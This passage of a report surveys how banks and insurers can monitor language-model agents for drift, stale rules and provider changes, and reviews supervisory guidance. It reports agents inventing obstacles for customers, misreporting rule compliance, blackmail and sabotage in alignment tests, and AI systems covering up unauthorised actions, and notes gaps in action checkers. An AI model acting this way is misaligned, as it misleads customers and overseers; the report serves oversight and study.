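The study also suggests that a bank could discourage agents from inventing obstacles by giving each one a truthful reply, such as "I can't access your balance at the moment", and letting it hand the conversation to a person. The researchers repeated the test with agents for mortgages, staff enquiries, compliance and fraud. Under the condition that first led the billing agent to invent obstacles, all of these agents did the same except the compliance agent, whose formal role let it say truthfully that it was not authorised to comment. Under the strictest condition, the compliance agent invented obstacles too.

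### Long sessions and long deployments

The bank agent's conduct changed within a single conversation, while its weights, its customer and the bank's rules stayed the same. This differs from a change in customers or rules over several months. A firm can often undo a change that happens within a conversation by starting a new conversation, but that won't update an old claims manual.

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses "drift" to mean the gradual worsening of agents' behaviour over many interactions. Rath describes groups of agents that work together and proposes a stability index of 12 measures, including how similar their answers stay, which tools they use and how often people have to correct them. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline.

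In the reported results, noticeable decline began after a median of 73 interactions. The task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for those that had drifted. Financial analysis was worst affected, with drift in 53.2% of systems by 500 interactions. Summarising old history, sending work to more stable agents and adding examples of early behaviour to the prompt together reduced drift by 81.5%.

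All of these results, including the success rates and the benefits of the remedies, come from a simulation of 847 workflows. Rath modelled the behaviour of systems built on GPT-4 and Claude models, and the simulation's own settings determined which answers counted as correct. The methods section makes clear that the workflows were simulated, although one passage describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services. The figures therefore can't show whether or how quickly a bank's agents get worse.

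One of the comparisons is also partly circular. Rath reports that drifted systems needed about three times as many human interventions as stable ones. But the rate of human intervention is one of the 12 measures in the index used to identify drifted systems, so some difference was inevitable.

Rath's suggested explanations are still worth testing. In a long session, old material may crowd out what matters, and an agent that reads its own earlier mistakes may repeat them. Rath also suggests that inputs may move away from the training data, but counting interactions doesn't measure that, because an agent could handle 500 nearly identical claims in a day or 50 very different ones in a year.

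A firm can separate the effects of session length and outside change by testing old and new cases in both short and long sessions. The accuracy figures below are invented to illustrate this test.

| | January's claims | July's claims |
|---|---|---|
| New session | 95% | 88% |
| Session that has already handled 200 claims | 90% | 83% |

Here a long session lowers the score by 5 points whichever claims the agent handles, and the change in claims lowers it by 7 points even in a new session. A firm that compared a new session in January with a long one in July would see only the combined fall from 95% to 83%. Restarting the session would recover 5 of those 12 points. The firm would have to find out what had changed about the claims to recover the other 7.

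Memory makes the distinction less clear. If the agent saves notes from one session and reads them in the next, a mistake can carry over after a restart. The firm should run the short-session test twice, once with an empty memory and once with the live agent's memory.

### Does alignment training carry over?

*Alignment training* is meant to make a model honest and keep it within proper limits. Developers can't train a model on every customer or claim it will handle, so they rely on this training to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that some kinds of training carry over much better than others.

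Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did one of these things in 22% of tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

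The researchers achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of quite different examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. On a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour, this training also did better than training on near-copies of the test. The model had apparently learned something it could apply outside the training examples, at least on these tests.

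The same study shows that good results on one test can give false reassurance. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A bank could be misled in the same way if it trained or tuned its agent on the exact cases in its conduct test.

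Kutasov and colleagues also traced much of the original problem to the alignment training for the Claude 4 models. Most of it consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and it did not carry over reliably when the models could take actions. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats helped, even though the model didn't need to use the tools. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that answers questions about claims honestly will behave as well once it can make payments.

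Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide more evidence that such training can carry over. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used for development, in longer conversations and on larger models. However, existing benchmarks could measure these failures, and a bank may not have a benchmark for the way its agent misleads customers.

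Lindsey (2026), writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The update sets out research priorities and doesn't report a controlled experiment, so it has no failure rate to compare with Kutasov and colleagues' results.

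These findings are compatible, because training on advice about dilemmas can carry over to fictional blackmail scenarios and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test. Neither the dilemmas nor the incidents involve loans or insurance claims, so they give little idea of how often a claims agent would mislead a customer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think the new name may have weakened the model's link to the character its safety training had shaped. Many firms give their customer-service agents new names. The experiment doesn't show that a brand name makes newer models less honest with customers, but a bank or insurer can check by running the same conduct tests under the model's original name and under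 the name customers will see.

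## Which detection methods carry over to language-model agents?

A bank or insurer that already has software, staff and alarm limits for monitoring scoring models may want to use the same methods on its agents. Most of these methods need changes, because an agent reads text and takes actions instead of returning a probability. Published tests of them on live claims agents are hard to find, so the judgments below are based mainly on how each method works and on experiments with other kinds of agent.

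| Method for a scoring model | Version for an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PSI on features | PSI on claim types, tests on text embeddings | Carries over with changes |
| PSI on scores | Rates of payment, referral, refusal and tool use | Carries over with changes |
| Predicted against actual outcomes | Audit samples, complaints, appeals and reversals | Carries over with changes |
| Sequential detectors | The same tests, applied to audit results | Carries over |
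| Challenger model | Replay of stored cases through two versions | Carries over with changes |
| Accuracy estimated from the model's own probabilities | The agent's stated confidence | Fails |
| Monitoring of explanations | The agent's stated reasons | Fails as proof of compliance |

The two methods that fail, monitoring the agent's confidence and checking its stated reasons, both rely on what the agent reports about its own work. An agent using an outdated claims limit would probably report the same confidence as it did before the limit changed. Its stated reasons are no more reliable, since agents in the *HANDBOOK.md* tests usually reported that they had followed rules they had just broken.

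### Monitoring claims and actions

An insurer can apply the PSI to claim types almost unchanged. If its claims go from 80% motor and 20% medical to an even split, the PSI is 0.42, above the usual limit of 0.25. If audits have measured the agent's accuracy on each type, the insurer can estimate its overall accuracy by reweighting those figures to the new mix, as lenders do with old loans. The estimate holds only while the agent's accuracy within each type stays the same.

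Claim types don't capture changes in what customers write. To detect those changes, the insurer can convert each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and train a classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones. But wording affects embeddings too, so if many customers began using chatbots to write their claims, the embeddings could shift while the losses stayed the same. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) gave nine older models prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, then embedded the answers. The average distance between answers, where 0 means no difference, ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.65 for a much smaller model. The study measured answers, not customers' claims, but an insurer has the same reason to measure how much distance ordinary rewording produces before it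 sets an alarm.

An agent doesn't produce a score, so the firm tracks how often the agent pays, refers or refuses a claim and how often it calls each tool. A sudden drop in calls to the policy database, for example, could mean the agent has stopped looking up limits. These rates also change when the mix of claims changes, so the firm should compare them within each claim type.

### Normal readings after a rule change

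Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 food-spoilage claims a month. Of these, 200 are for AUD 480, and payments on the other 800 average AUD 150, counting refusals as zero. The insurer lowers the limit from AUD 500 to AUD 300 for losses from 1 July. Suppose also that all July's claims are for July losses and that the insurer's stored test cases have the same mix as its live claims. The table compares an agent that still uses the old limit with one that uses the new limit, where neither makes any other mistakes.

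| Reading | June | July, old limit | July, new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI of claim types and amounts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of claims paid | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average payment per claim | AUD 206 | AUD 206 | AUD 180 |
| Test score with June's answers | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Test score with July's answers | – | 80% | 100% |
| AUD 480 claims paid correctly | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

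The outdated agent gets every affected claim wrong, but its inputs, action rates and score on the old test are the same as in June. The corrected agent scores lower on that test because the answer key is out of date, so an insurer that blocks any update with a lower test score would block the fix.

The insurer could detect the error from the average payment, but only if it expected the average to fall. It can calculate in advance that the new limit should reduce the average by 200 × AUD 130 / 1,000 = AUD 26. If individual payments have a standard deviation of AUD 150, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of about AUD 7, so the insurer would notice that the average hadn't fallen. A rule that cut only ten payments a month by AUD 130 each would reduce the average by AUD 1.30, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation.

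The insurer therefore needs to relabel its test cases whenever a rule changes.

1. **Find the affected cases.** Staff tag each stored case in advance with the clauses that determine its answer. When a clause changes, they can list the cases that depend on it.
2. **Approve new answers.** Someone with authority over the policy confirms what the agent should now do.
3. **Keep the dates.** Each answer needs the dates of loss to which it applies, since the old limit still covers June's losses.
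4. **Add cases near the boundary.** With a deductible of AUD 50, the new limit affects claims above AUD 350. The test should include claims just below and just above that amount, with losses on 30 June and 1 July.
5. **Run the test before the rule takes effect.** The insurer can then correct the agent before it pays a customer the wrong amount.

### Replaying stored cases through two versions

Lenders run a challenger model alongside the live one to see where the two disagree. An insurer can do something similar by sending stored claims through two versions of its agent, with a simulated payment tool so that nobody gets paid twice. *RADE* (2026), a framework for safer language-model systems, defines a simple measure of the difference:

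D = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes,

where an outcome is a type of action, such as answering, declining to answer or escalating to a person. Suppose both versions pay 900 of 1,000 stored claims, but the new one refuses 40 that the old one paid and pays 40 that the old one refused. The payment rate hasn't changed, but D is 8%. *RADE* does not treat a nonzero D as a failure, because an update may correct mistakes. The measure tells reviewers which 80 claims to read.

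D misses a change in content when the type of action stays the same. Paying AUD 430 and paying AUD 300 both count as paying, so an insurer should also compare amounts. It should also run the old version twice, as in the test for unequal treatment. If those two runs differ on 6% of claims, a D of 8% is much weaker evidence that the update changed anything than it would be if the runs matched.

Replaying old claims detects changes in the agent, but drift often happens outside it. If the weights, documents and tools have stayed the same, replaying last year's claims will show only the agent's usual variation between runs. For a closer equivalent of a challenger trained on newer data, an insurer can run a copy of the agent with an empty memory and a search index newly built from the current manual. If the copy pays AUD 300 on a live claim and the main agent proposes AUD 430, the main agent probably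 has an outdated rule in its memory or index. This comparison can't show whether the manual itself is out of date.

Replay is especially useful before a firm adopts a new language model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes compatibility gates, automatic checks that block an update until someone reviews any failure to meet the firm's standards. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new version of the model. Its monitor compares embeddings of the agent's written reasoning with an approved pattern, and a new model may write differently even when its decisions are sound. The firm would have to replace the pattern before the agent could resume work. That rule is strict for an agent handling a surge of claims after a storm, but a firm can avoid the interruption if its provider lets it keep using the old version during testing.

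### How many files to audit

Audit samples replace the comparison of predicted with actual defaults. They are faster, because a qualified reviewer can decide a claim again within days, while a lender may wait a year or more for a default. But audits take up reviewers' time, so the firm needs to know how much it can learn from a sample of a given size.

If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that n random files contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

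p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

If reviewers find no errors in 300 files, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. The bound rises to about 1.6% with one error and about 2.6% with three. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the firm needs to review about 3,000 files and find no errors.

These bounds assume that reviewers are always right. The experts who checked *InsClaimBench* files made the correct payment decision 97% of the time. At that rate, one reviewer would wrongly dispute about nine of 300 correctly handled files, so the firm could not confirm an error rate below 1%. If three reviewers with the same accuracy decide each file independently and the majority wins, the panel's error rate falls to about 0.26%, but it would still wrongly dispute about eight of 3,000 correctly handled files. Majority voting doesn't help if all three reviewers have the same outdated manual.

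An agent can have a low overall error rate and still get one rule wrong every time. If a new rule affects one claim in 500, a random sample of 300 claims has a 55% chance of containing none that are affected. After a rule change, the insurer should also draw a separate sample from the claims the new rule affects, and twenty would be enough to reveal an agent that gets them all wrong.

Some mistakes cost much more than others, so if an insurer can afford to audit only 300 of the 10,000 claims an agent handles, it may want to check more of the agent's costly actions.

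| Action | Claims | Files in a simple random sample | Files in a weighted sample | Errors in the weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 9,000 | 270 | 100 | 2 |
| Refusal | 800 | 24 | 100 | 5 |
| Large payment | 200 | 6 | 100 | 8 |

Six large payments without an error would leave an upper bound of 39%, compared with 3% for a hundred. But the weighted sample's raw error rate, 15 / 300 = 5%, is too high as an estimate for all claims, because the sample contains too many refusals and large payments. The insurer has to weight each error rate by that action's share of claims:

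0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 8% = 2.4%.

The weighted sample makes this overall estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of the same size. The insurer should also keep the weights the same from month to month, or correct for any change, so that it doesn't mistake a different sampling plan for a change in the agent.

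The sequential detectors described earlier also work on audit results. If the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, a running score designed to detect that change typically reaches its alarm level after about 110 audited files. The audited files must be a random sample, unless the firm keeps a separate score for each type of action.

Complaints and appeals cost less than audits but come mostly from customers who received too little. Staff reversals are more informative when staff review every decision of one kind, as Allianz's handlers do with possible rejections of food-spoilage claims. If staff used to overturn 4% of proposed rejections and now overturn 12%, either the agent or the claims have probably changed. This check doesn't cover the agent's decisions to pay, and it depends on staff reviewing each case carefully.

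### Detecting a provider's unannounced change

Many firms rent a language model from a provider, so they can't inspect its weights and may not know when the provider changes them. An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tests. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow prompts to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. The provider labeled these versions separately, but a smaller change may come without a new label to warn the firm.

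Some of these changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A firm can look for such changes by sending the same prompts at different times and testing whether the answers come from the same distribution. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with a KS test on linguistic features of the generated text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a one-letter prompt, "x", and one token (a word or part of a word) of output. It tracks the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the most likely tokens, which some providers report.

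1. Send the prompt N times when the firm approves the agent, and N times later.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each batch. The test statistic, S, is the average absolute difference between the two batches across all tokens.
3. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two new batches, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
4. If very few random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, the service has probably changed.

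The random splits are necessary because log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests even when the model stays the same. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method detected changes as small as one further training step. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers declined to give details of suspected changes, though one said it makes changes regularly. The count is uncertain because nobody could confirm most of the changes, and the researchers deliberately set a high alarm threshold, so they may have missed small ones. The method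 also requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large model marketplace returned them.

The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's output. It uses short prompts for which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens appears. The method sends five such prompts three times each. If the ties are intact, all three answers to a given prompt will match 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), but this will happen on all five prompts only 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵).

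Daily tests over 23 days found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. A larger search found suitable prompts for just over three-quarters of the endpoints it covered.

An agent's choice of tool may be more useful to test than its text. *AgentProv* (2026) tests which tool a model selects, because many services return only a structured action and providers' hidden prompts can alter the wording. It cites an earlier text-based test that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. A firm that repeats any of these tests daily needs to control false alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this with a running score similar to the one for audit files.

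An alarm from the cheap test shows that something changed, but not whether claims decisions changed. A software update on the provider's servers can shift probabilities without affecting any payments. The firm should therefore replay its stored claims when the test raises an alarm. It shouldn't rely on the test alone, because the test can also miss faults. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, it would affect only about two or three of 15 test requests, and the result could look like ordinary noise.

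### Using a second model as a judge

Reviewers can read a few hundred files a month, but a *model judge*, a language model that grades another system's work, can read all of them. The judge makes errors, and the firm can estimate their effect from files that people have also reviewed. Suppose the judge marks 4% of 10,000 decisions as wrong. In an audit of 300 of them, it flags 12, but reviewers find that four of the flagged decisions are correct and that the judge missed one error. The reviewers' count is therefore nine, or 3%, compared with the judge's 4% on the same files. Subtracting that one-point difference from the judge's rate for all 10,000 decisions gives a corrected estimate of 3%. Its standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for an estimate from the 300 audited files alone. The gain in precision is modest in this example, and it would disappear if the judge and the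 reviewers often disagreed.

A judge can also become less accurate without changing. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define *judge drift* as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard as the cases or policies change. They had judges score online-shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and rewrote the judges' prompts at intervals using human scores. After 214 of 500 turns, they abruptly changed the mix of scores. In one set of runs, before the change, a judge with an updated scoring guide made errors 58% smaller than those of a judge with the original prompt. Immediately after the change its errors were 12% larger, and by the end they were smaller again, by 25%.

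After the change, all 12 combinations of judge and update method lost some of their advantage over the original prompt. All 12 beat it by the end, but most did not regain their full advantage. An insurer would probably recover more slowly, because Kleinkop and colleagues supplied the correct human score immediately after every turn. They changed which conversations arrived but kept the scoring rules the same, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge adapts to a rule change such as a new claims limit.

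Each week, Netflix uses human ratings to check the language-model judges that grade short explanations of its recommendations (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). At least three people rate each of about 300 explanations. The sample includes explanations that the judge accepted immediately, accepted after revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer titles. A judge triggers an alert if its agreement with the majority rating is more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. No judge triggered an alert during a five-week test, but the reviewers found recurring problems that the agreement figures did not show, such as explanations that met every criterion but were confusing.

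When Netflix revises its guidelines, both the human raters and the judges get the new version. An insurer would need to do the same with its claims rules. But if nobody updates the shared guidelines, the reviewers and the judge will both approve payments under the old limit, and their high agreement will hide the error.

The provider of a judge can also change its underlying model. If the share of decisions that a judge accepts falls from 95% to 90%, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with *anchors*, a fixed set of cases that people have already graded. The current judge regrades some of these cases at regular intervals. Because the cases and the human grades stay the same, only a change in the judge can systematically widen or narrow the gap between its grades and the human grades.

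Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers and summaries, using 200 anchors and regrading one after every five new items. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, with or without a real decline in the product, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent results, raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot runs where nothing had changed.

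The anchors have to reveal a change in the judge before the main monitor flags the product. With only 50 anchors, one of them regraded after every 20 items, the method wrongly flagged the product in 48 of 60 runs with an artificially harsher judge. Such an error could lead an insurer to withdraw a sound agent.

Anchors also need new labels when a rule changes. Suppose the anchor set includes an AUD 430 payment that reviewers marked as correct under the old limit. A judge with the new limit will mark it as wrong, so the test will show judge drift even though the judge is right. A judge that still has the old limit will pass the test.

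### Checking each action before it happens

Audits and judges usually find mistakes after the agent has acted. An *action checker* reviews a proposed action and can stop it. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model to check every tool call that would change data, such as booking a flight or issuing compensation. The checker receives the company's policy, a checklist generated from that policy, and the whole conversation. If the agent has skipped a step, the checker blocks the call and returns instructions for what to do next.

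In a version without the checklist, removing the customer's and agent's messages left the checker unable to confirm consent, and the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a permitted action.

In *POLICYGUIDE* (2026), the same three researchers convert the policy into a graph of required steps. A second model tracks the agent's position in the graph and guides the agent after each customer message, so that a missed step can be corrected before the agent proposes an action. The table shows how often GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, completed a task correctly in all four attempts on τ²-bench, which builds on the τ-bench tasks described earlier.

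| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuard also raised the airline results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72% to 78% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48% to 60%. It helped mainly by stopping actions that the policy forbids. All three agents succeeded on all four attempts at every airline task that required a refusal, but they improved little on tasks that required a permitted action. PolicyGuide made by far its largest gain in telecom, where agents must diagnose a fault, give instructions and verify the result, in that order. Many of those steps don't change data, so PolicyGuard never checks them. Neither system made much difference in retail.

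A claims process with identity checks, evidence requirements and a final payment resembles these tasks, but the simulated customers and policies came from other industries. The checkers also have gaps that would matter to an insurer. PolicyGuard does not check promises, so an agent could tell a customer that a refund is coming without calling the payment tool. PolicyGuide stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignored its guidance and immediately tried again could make the change. PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 per conversation, or about $40,000 for 100,000 claims if each takes one conversation.

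Both systems read the policy that the firm supplies, so a checker with the old claims manual would approve the AUD 430 payment. Neither experiment changed the policy partway through. Kang and colleagues warn that generated workflows may reproduce errors in the source policy. An old rule can also remain in the checklist or the graph after staff have corrected the manual.

An insurer can reduce this risk by giving the checker current limits and effective dates from a separate table that the policy owners maintain. If staff update the table but the agent still uses the old limit, the checker will block the payment, and staff could detect the stale rule from a sudden rise in blocked payments on 1 July. If staff update the agent but forget the table, the checker would not block payments under a lower limit, because AUD 300 is also below the old maximum. The checker should therefore recalculate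 the payment and compare it with the agent's amount, instead of checking only that the agent has stayed within the limit.

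## What do supervisors expect once a system is in use?

Banks and insurers mostly choose their own monitoring methods, but supervisors influence how much monitoring firms do and how they respond to the results. Supervisors have written most about banks' scoring models and much less about language-model agents. Several of the best-known texts don't cover an agent that pays small insurance claims.

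The texts also differ in legal force. A firm that breaks a law or a regulator's rule can face a penalty for that alone. Guidance describes what a supervisor considers sound practice. A firm that departs from it may have to explain why, but doing so is not itself an offence.

### Scoring models at US banks

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2, is the main US text on scoring models. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance.

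Under SR 26-2, monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, activities, clients, data or market conditions change. That list is broad enough to include both population shift and concept drift. The guidance also describes comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes. If the model's performance has worsened, the bank may adjust the output by hand, recalibrate the model or build a new one, depending on the bank's policy.

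How often a bank monitors a model depends on the type of model, the availability of new data and how much the bank relies on the results. The old guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no interval.

Even a yearly review can be slow to detect a rise in defaults because loan outcomes take time to appear, but a fixed review date makes it harder for a bank to forget about a minor model.

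The three agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. It also applies to models that a bank buys from a vendor. A bank that approves loans with a model like Upstart's should compare the model's predictions with its own borrowers' outcomes, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

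SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so a bank can skip a suggested check. According to a footnote, however, regulators may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, as mentioned earlier, and describes these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should instead use their general risk management to decide what controls such systems need. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software that doesn't rely on statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank's agent and the fixed check in its payment system could therefore both use an outdated refund limit without either counting as a model under SR 26-2.

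### The OCC's questions about agents

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) gives its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI in their ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments and customer service. The title is misleading, because the framework doesn't assume that banks are using systems more intelligent than people. A footnote cites a recent executive order and defines "super intelligence" as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities.

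The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance already covers other models. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises its points on monitoring and change:

- **Performance monitoring.** A bank may set its measures, alarm limits and reporting according to how much harm a system could do, how independently it acts, and how quickly it changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.
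- **Material change.** After a material change, a bank may reassess the risk and document again what the agent is for, which data and systems it can use, what it may do, and when a person should review its work or suspend it.

A decision rule can perform well on average even when it is out of date. Paying attention to rare events could help a bank notice this, but only if the bank is looking for this kind of failure.

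The point about material changes would be useful when a bank's provider replaces the language model behind an agent. But the bank has to know about the replacement, and providers don't always announce it.

The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, even if the technology is simple. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a bank should watch an agent that issues refunds more closely than one that summarises complaints, even if both use the same language model.

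Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks can still read it to learn what an examiner might ask.

Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that routine examinations already include detailed questions about AI governance, vendors and kill switches, which shut a system down. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that three top US regulators have been questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. These reports concern control and security more than outdated rules, but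 a bank that can't describe how it supervises an agent would struggle to answer questions on either subject.

### The UK: model risk and customer outcomes

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out what it expects of banks' models in supervisory statement SS1/23. Banks should keep monitoring the performance of approved models and define triggers for a review when performance falls or operating conditions change, according to *AI governance for financial services*, a guide from the compliance-software company SureCloud. SS1/23 is aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so it doesn't cover an insurer's claims agent.

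According to the consultancy Jaywing, the PRA has observed that boards often approve AI models without clear limits on acceptable performance or uncertainty. Suppose a lender's model forecasts a default rate of 3.2% and the actual rate is 4.4%. If the board never decided how large an error it would accept, the risk team has no agreed point at which it must act. Jaywing also warns that AI models can deteriorate faster than existing monitoring cycles can detect.

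The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms, including lenders and insurers, treat customers. It has not written separate rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that existing rules apply, including the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm's business. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to support them in pursuing their financial objectives. Firms must monitor the results for customers and act when those results are poor.

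The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervisory work and testing programmes for firms. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) identifies three main subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules, and LawFuel expects supervisors to examine firms' use of AI more closely. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning of enforcement over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms.

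In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a financial firm remains responsible when it buys its technology from someone else. The firm should also establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have given an agent.

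A technology company may need to reassess whether it requires FCA authorisation as its product gains new functions. An app that only presents financial information might not need it, but adding a tool that arranges loans could change that, even if the app's language model keeps the same weights.

Commentary on the FCA's approach connects it more directly to drift. The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale* reports that the FCA expects firms to test the real effects on consumers as well as technical performance. The article also advises checking for model drift, bias and other changes that could harm customers. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review*, a consultancy's guide to an FCA review of AI in retail finance, recommends that boards ask for regular reports on model drift and tests of customer outcomes.

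A duty to monitor outcomes has an advantage over a duty to monitor a model, because it applies whether harm comes from a change in customers, an old document or a new language model. If an insurer's agent underpays people, the insurer has to deal with the harm, but may never discover it if it measures only complaints and processing times.

### Insurers in the United States and Europe

US states regulate insurance, so neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework applies to an insurer's claims department. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, which each state can choose whether to issue. The bulletin asks insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI throughout the insurance process, including claims, and to make senior managers responsible for it.

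The NAIC bulletin defines model drift as a decline in a model's performance caused by differences between its training data and the data it now receives, and includes drift among the things insurers should assess. This definition fits a fraud model whose cases have changed better than it fits an agent with a stale claims rule, because the agent's claims can look exactly as they did before. However, the bulletin also reminds insurers that state laws on unfair trade practices and claims settlement apply whatever technology they use.

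The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questions state regulators can ask an insurer about how much it uses AI, how it governs the technology, and which high-risk systems and data it relies on. States began piloting it in 2026. The tool helps regulators learn which systems an insurer has, but even an accurate list of them won't show whether each agent has the current rules.

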